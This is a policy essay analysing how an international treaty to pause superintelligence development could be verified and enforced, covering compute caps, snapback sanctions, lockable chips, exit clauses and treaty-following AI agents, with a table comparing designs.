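*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains the most complete set of rules for such a treaty. The institute wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. That many H100s were worth about $500,000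 in 2025 and would need about two years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations.

The rule about chips would shorten disputes over violations as well as the search for them. If a treaty capped only training, a government caught with a secret data centre could dispute its purpose. Under the draft, the undeclared chips would themselves be the breach, as a single leftover missile would have been under the INF Treaty. Advance notification could work similarly, because any large run a government had not announced would be illegal whatever its purpose.

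The draft's cap is so low that companies could not legally repeat training runs they finished by early 2025, such as the one for DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A low cap is also easier to break with hidden chips. Ten thousand chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. Inspectors would have almost no chance of catching the run itself, so they would have to find the chips beforehand.

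The time available for a response can also shrink while everyone complies. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Each country's payoff is 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a secret breakout that succeeds and 1.0 for an open race. To deter a breakout, monitoring needs about a 32 percent chance of exposing it in time, the same fraction (0.7/2.2) as in the compliance condition. About two in three attempts would still succeed, but a rational government would not make one, because it would lose more from failure (1.5) than it would gain from success (0.7).

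At the start of Gan's pause, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to overtake the frozen leader. Because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, it would need 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 after two. As this time shrinks, deterring a breakout requires more monitoring. In month 19 it falls below 6.9 months, and the monitoring needed then costs more than the agreement is worth. The pause could last until month 32 if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries could not sustain a pause at all if it cost twice as much.

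If both sides did verified safety research, the original pause would last until month 25, because cooperation would be worth more. Gan concedes that no evidence guides the values behind the payoffs, so the dates are only illustrative. But the mechanism seems sound, and it is a reason to limit the total stock of chips as well as training runs. If neither country could add chips, the pause should last much longer.

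### Raising the cost of getting caught

In the worked treaty, a penalty that cut the caught cheater's payoff from 2 to 1 would raise the tolerance from 33 to 50 percent. Researchers have studied penalties less than detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce limits on AI, covers detection but does not specify a response that would deter a violator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also does not address enforcement.

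The draft by Scher and colleagues includes harsher penalties for worse violations. Its council could order reprimands, extra monitoring and the surrender of hardware. Members could also impose sanctions and visa bans and, if nothing else worked, disrupt the development of superintelligence. The council would start with two members, the United States and China. This would work well against a third country, but if either member cheated, it would hold half the seats, and its punishment would depend on what the other was willing to do alone.

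The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Beijing will not accept a deal to pace AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore want Washington to use its power over China before any treaty exists. They say it should be ready to threaten throttling and trade that threat for a mutual deal.

Computing power is the obvious thing to restrict, and there are signs that restricting it would hurt. Tencent said in November 2026 that its next AI model would be late, and Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028. An analyst quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* blames American export controls for the delays to Chinese models.

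But a threat deters only if it is conditional. If the United States withholds the same chips whether or not China complies, China's payoffs from complying, cheating and getting caught all fall by the same amount, and the fraction (*t* − *c*)/(*t* − *p*) does not change. Dario Amodei's September essay had this weakness. He called for a ban on chip sales and a crackdown on China's remote access to data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Beijing had no reason to think that slowing down would get it the chips. A bargain of the kind Goldstein and Salib propose would have to include something that Washington would give back.

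China can also restrict exports that the United States needs. Sam Bresnick, in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026), writes that Beijing's controls on rare earths "spooked" the Trump administration into a technological détente. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). China's leverage weakens Washington's threat, but it would make a treaty fairer. The United States also needs a reason to comply, and an American president might fear a cut in magnet supplies more than a reprimand.

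The United States may also lose its leverage. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes American policy as split between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly. If Washington trades away its chip controls for soybean purchases or tariff cuts, it can no longer offer to lift them in return for a limit on AI. Chinese negotiators may also distrust any deal made under pressure. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist recalls citing Cold War nuclear cooperation as an example to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

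### Snapback

A *snapback* is a clause that restores penalties automatically unless a vote stops it. The best-known example is in the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Any party to the deal could notify the Council of serious non-performance. The old UN sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Permanent members can normally veto sanctions, but here they could veto only that resolution, which would not stop the sanctions from returning.

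On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany gave notice that Iran was in breach. Russia and China objected, but two attempts to keep or extend the sanctions relief failed for lack of votes, and the sanctions returned a month after the notice. Russia and China called their return invalid and said they would not recognise it.

So the clause got around two vetoes, but it could not make the countries that held them enforce the result. It also did not lead to quick action. Iran first exceeded its enrichment limits in July 2019, but the three governments waited six years to give notice, until weeks before their right to do so expired. The United States tried to use the clause in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, but most Council members replied that it had lost the right to do so.

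A snapback also needs existing penalties that the parties have suspended. Between Washington and Beijing, these could be export controls. In a version of this already used in trade, China suspended its October 2025 controls until a set date, and AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) described how they would return automatically when the truce ran out. In an AI treaty, the United States could suspend some chip controls and China some rare earth controls, and both sets would return 30 days after a formal finding of a breach.

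If this reduced a caught cheater's payoff to 1 and shortened the year-long lag by removing three months of argument, the tolerance would reach 60 percent. But whoever made the formal finding would have a lot of power, and each side would want a veto over it. If both sides had one, the snapback would never work.

### Chips that need more than one key

From 1959 to 1963 Britain hosted American Thor nuclear missiles that neither country could launch alone, because a British and an American officer each held a key. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe something similar for AI chips. Each chip would share a tamper-resistant casing with a second processor that controlled what the chip could do.

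In one version, chips need licences that expire, and each group of countries can refuse to renew the other's. In another, the chips carry a set of rules, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size unless the model passes safety tests. The chips accept new rules only if all the parties, or a large majority, have signed them cryptographically. No government could then leave the treaty overnight, because none could rewrite the rules alone. A government could build a new stock of chips without locks, but that would take time and others might notice.

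If a rival could switch off most of a cheater's chips, getting caught might be worth 0 to the cheater, and the tolerance for a declared data centre would rise to 60 percent. The effect on hidden sites could be larger. Aarne and Petrie note that a government might claim to have lost some chips and then use them in secret. If licences lasted three months, the missing chips would stop working at the next renewal, and a request for a replacement, or the lack of one, would be an early sign of trouble. If that cut the lag for a hidden site from three years to three months, its tolerance would rise from 13 to 80 percent, a much larger gain against hidden chips than from any other measure in this section.

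Enforcing a treaty through locks on AI chips would work only for chips that had them, and the millions already in use would need new hardware or close monitoring. China would have to fit locks to its own chips as well, and each side would suspect the other of leaving a back door. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each device, one from each side, so that it locks if their outputs differ. They also suggest testing a random sample of devices. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, testing one device in a thousand would give inspectors a 63 percent chance of catching at least one.

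The worst case is that one government secretly learns to break the locks. It could then refuse to sign any change to the rules, and its rival's chips would stay restricted while its own ran freely. Under a treaty that relied only on inspection, the rival could at least resume its own work as soon as it discovered the cheating. Aarne and Petrie accept that this risk alone might keep important states out of the treaty. The Thor missiles are only a partly reassuring precedent, because Britain and the United States were allies.

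Aarne and Petrie also ask when such treaties would be stable. Suppose a government values winning the race at 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power, and thinks that breaking the treaty first would give it a 75 percent chance of winning. They calculate that a chance of catastrophe of around 10 percent would be enough to keep it in the treaty. A simple check gives a similar figure, since breaking the treaty is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 times the present balance before counting catastrophe, and a risk of about 11 percent lowers that to 1. But the result depends heavily on how much the government values winning, and if winning is worth 3 times the present balance, the risk has to be 56 percent.

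### An honest way out

A treaty that is too hard to leave can encourage secret breach. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a government is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little freedom to change its mind. Finke recommends a fixed term. When the term began, the parties would set up an organisation to specify the conditions under which AI development could safely continue. A withdrawal clause like the ABM Treaty's would let a party leave earlier if extraordinary events required it.

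Finke reviewed eight arms control and environmental agreements and found that none specified a condition for ending it once it had succeeded. Possible *relaxation conditions* for loosening an AI treaty's cap include a vote by an expert council or proof that engineers have solved certain safety problems. But governments may disagree with the experts, and companies would try to satisfy the letter of any test but not its purpose. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers who expected no renewal would spend the last months preparing to race.

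Finke suggests requiring four months' notice for early withdrawal, less than in about 70 percent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke considers a country outside the treaty that has just bought enough chips to reach the cap. The fastest builders have finished a frontier data centre in about four months, so members who gave notice when construction began could be free to respond when the data centre was finished.

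A four-month notice period makes sense when the threat comes from outside the treaty. It helps a party less when its partner is the one leaving, because the partner can also use those months to prepare. Inspections should therefore continue until the last day of notice, and the parties could freeze their chip stocks during that period.

An exit clause helps prevent cheating only if a government that gets caught ends up worse off than one that leaves. Suppose a change in domestic politics reduces a government's payoff from complying with the treaty in the worked example to 1. It could leave and earn 1.5 in an open race. But if it thinks there is a one-in-three chance of the race ending within a year, and the response to a breach takes that long, secret cheating is worth 3. Even if detection were instant, it would still cheat, because a caught cheater earns 2, more than it would get by leaving.

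If penalties for secret breach cut a caught cheater's payoff to 0, open withdrawal went unpunished, and the response took three months, the government would withdraw openly rather than cheat unless it put the chance of the race ending within a year above 76 percent. Sanctions that punished withdrawal and breach alike would remove much of the advantage of withdrawing openly. This matters especially for the United States, which has mostly left agreements openly. If it left an AI treaty the same way, its partners would at least know they had lost the treaty.

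Gan's results also support short terms. A pause that stays enforceable for about nineteen months should probably expire or come up for renewal before then, so that the parties can add monitoring or reset the cap. A five-year agreement might look more serious but still end in a secret breach in its second or third year.

### AI agents that refuse orders

Governments may soon carry out much of their work through AI agents, including research that a treaty restricts. *Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that follow their government's instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. If the agents reliably refused to breach the treaty, the government's commitment would be self-enforcing, since a ministry could not secretly use them to improve a forbidden model.

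A government has an obvious reason to want its rival to use such agents, but an instrumental state might also keep them itself. Leaders in Beijing or Washington who wanted to comply with a treaty would benefit if their own laboratories and armed forces could not break it without permission. A rival might also accept fewer inspections from a government whose agents it had tested. If the same agents ran a large part of the government's work, removing the restriction could be slow and risky.

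None of these reasons would stop leaders who had decided to cheat. They could keep a second set of agents without the restriction, or retrain the first. The other side would have to verify which model was running on which chips, which is the same problem as verifying a cap on training. So treaty-following agents do little to replace inspection, though they could mean that cheating takes more people and preparation.

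A treaty design must also settle who interprets the treaty. If Russia had used AI agents required to follow the Budapest Memorandum in 2014, the agents would have had to accept or reject Putin's claim that it no longer bound Russia, and the Russian government would have trained them. The paper discusses special interpretive rules and arbitral bodies, which might help if the agents had to follow a ruling even when their own government disputed it. A government that writes security exceptions into its statutes would probably ask for an exception to that requirement too.

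### Which design matters most

For declared data centres, a quick response matters most. Cutting the lag from a year to three months raises the tolerance from 33 to 80 percent. Punishment alone would achieve the same result only if it reduced a caught cheater's payoff from 2 to about −5, which would probably take a penalty on the scale of war. Combining inspection with a moderate penalty raises the tolerance to 94 percent, so a government would comply even if it thought powerful AI was almost certain to arrive within the year.

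The ranking holds under other payoffs. With Gan's figures, the tolerance is 99 percent at a lag of three months, 68 percent at one year and 32 percent at three years. The tolerance also depends on how much a state would gain by cheating. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that Americans who think pacing would let China win misread Beijing's capabilities. If that is right and undetected cheating is worth 4 to China instead of 5, China's tolerance rises from 33 to 50 percent without any more inspectors. The same may not hold for the United States, which has more chips to cheat with.

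Hidden sites remain the main weakness, because inspections of declared data centres don't address them and even a heavy penalty raises the tolerance only from 13 to 21 percent. Even with that penalty, a government that saw a one-in-four chance of the race ending within a year would keep its declared data centres within the cap and hide 10,000 chips elsewhere. This may be too pessimistic, since such a small programme would bring less benefit than a full one. If it were worth 3.5 instead of 5, the tolerance would be 31 percent without any other measures. Licences that expire could help much more, but nobody has yet built locks that both governments would trust.

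### A ban on autonomous weapons

With autonomous weapons, the uncertainty is about when a war will start, because a banned mode is most valuable in battle. Inspectors would be unlikely to find a software setting in peacetime, and the designs that depend on large numbers of chips would not help. Aarne and Petrie suggest that secure processors in drones could one day prove that the drones would refuse offensive missions, but they call this one of their most speculative ideas. An army could also build drones without the processor from cheap parts.

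Retaliation is easier under a ban on a mode of drone operation than under a compute cap. An army that saw its enemy using the banned mode could switch its own drones to it within days, if it had the software ready. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all had poison gas but did not use it on European battlefields, largely because each expected the enemy to respond with gas.

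But this kind of deterrence requires each side to keep the banned weapon, so it supports a ban on use but undermines a ban on development. China has drawn this distinction since 2018. Deterrence also fails once each side believes the other has started using the weapon, as Russia and Ukraine might both already claim. States would be more likely to comply with a narrow ban on weapons that nobody can switch off, because an army gains little by breaking it.

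The table lists each design's tolerance in the worked treaty and its likely effect on a weapons ban. The lag is one year for the declared site and three years for the hidden one unless otherwise noted.

| Design | Payoffs (comply, cheat, caught) | Declared data centre | Hidden group of 10,000 chips | Ban on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap alone | 3, 5, 2 | 33% | 13% | Weak in peacetime |
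| First cap half as deep | 2.25, 2.75, 1.75 | 50% | 21% | Helps if limited to weapons nobody can stop |
| Shared benefits, withdrawn on breach | 3.5, 5.5, 2 | 43% | 17% | Little effect |
| Limit on something both sides fear | 3, 4, 2 | 50% | 21% | The most promising |
| Permanent inspection (three-month lag at declared sites) | 3, 5, 2 | 80% | 13% | Little effect |
| Trade or chip penalties | 3, 5, 1 | 50% | 21% | Depends on proving the breach |
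| Snapback (nine-month lag at declared sites) | 3, 5, 1 | 60% | 21% | Depends on proving the breach |
| Chip locks a rival can trigger | 3, 5, 0 | 60% | 26% | Speculative |
| Expiring licences on every chip (three-month lag at hidden sites) | 3, 5, 2 | 33% | 80% | Little effect |
| Inspection plus penalties | 3, 5, 1 | 94% | 21% | Little effect in peacetime |
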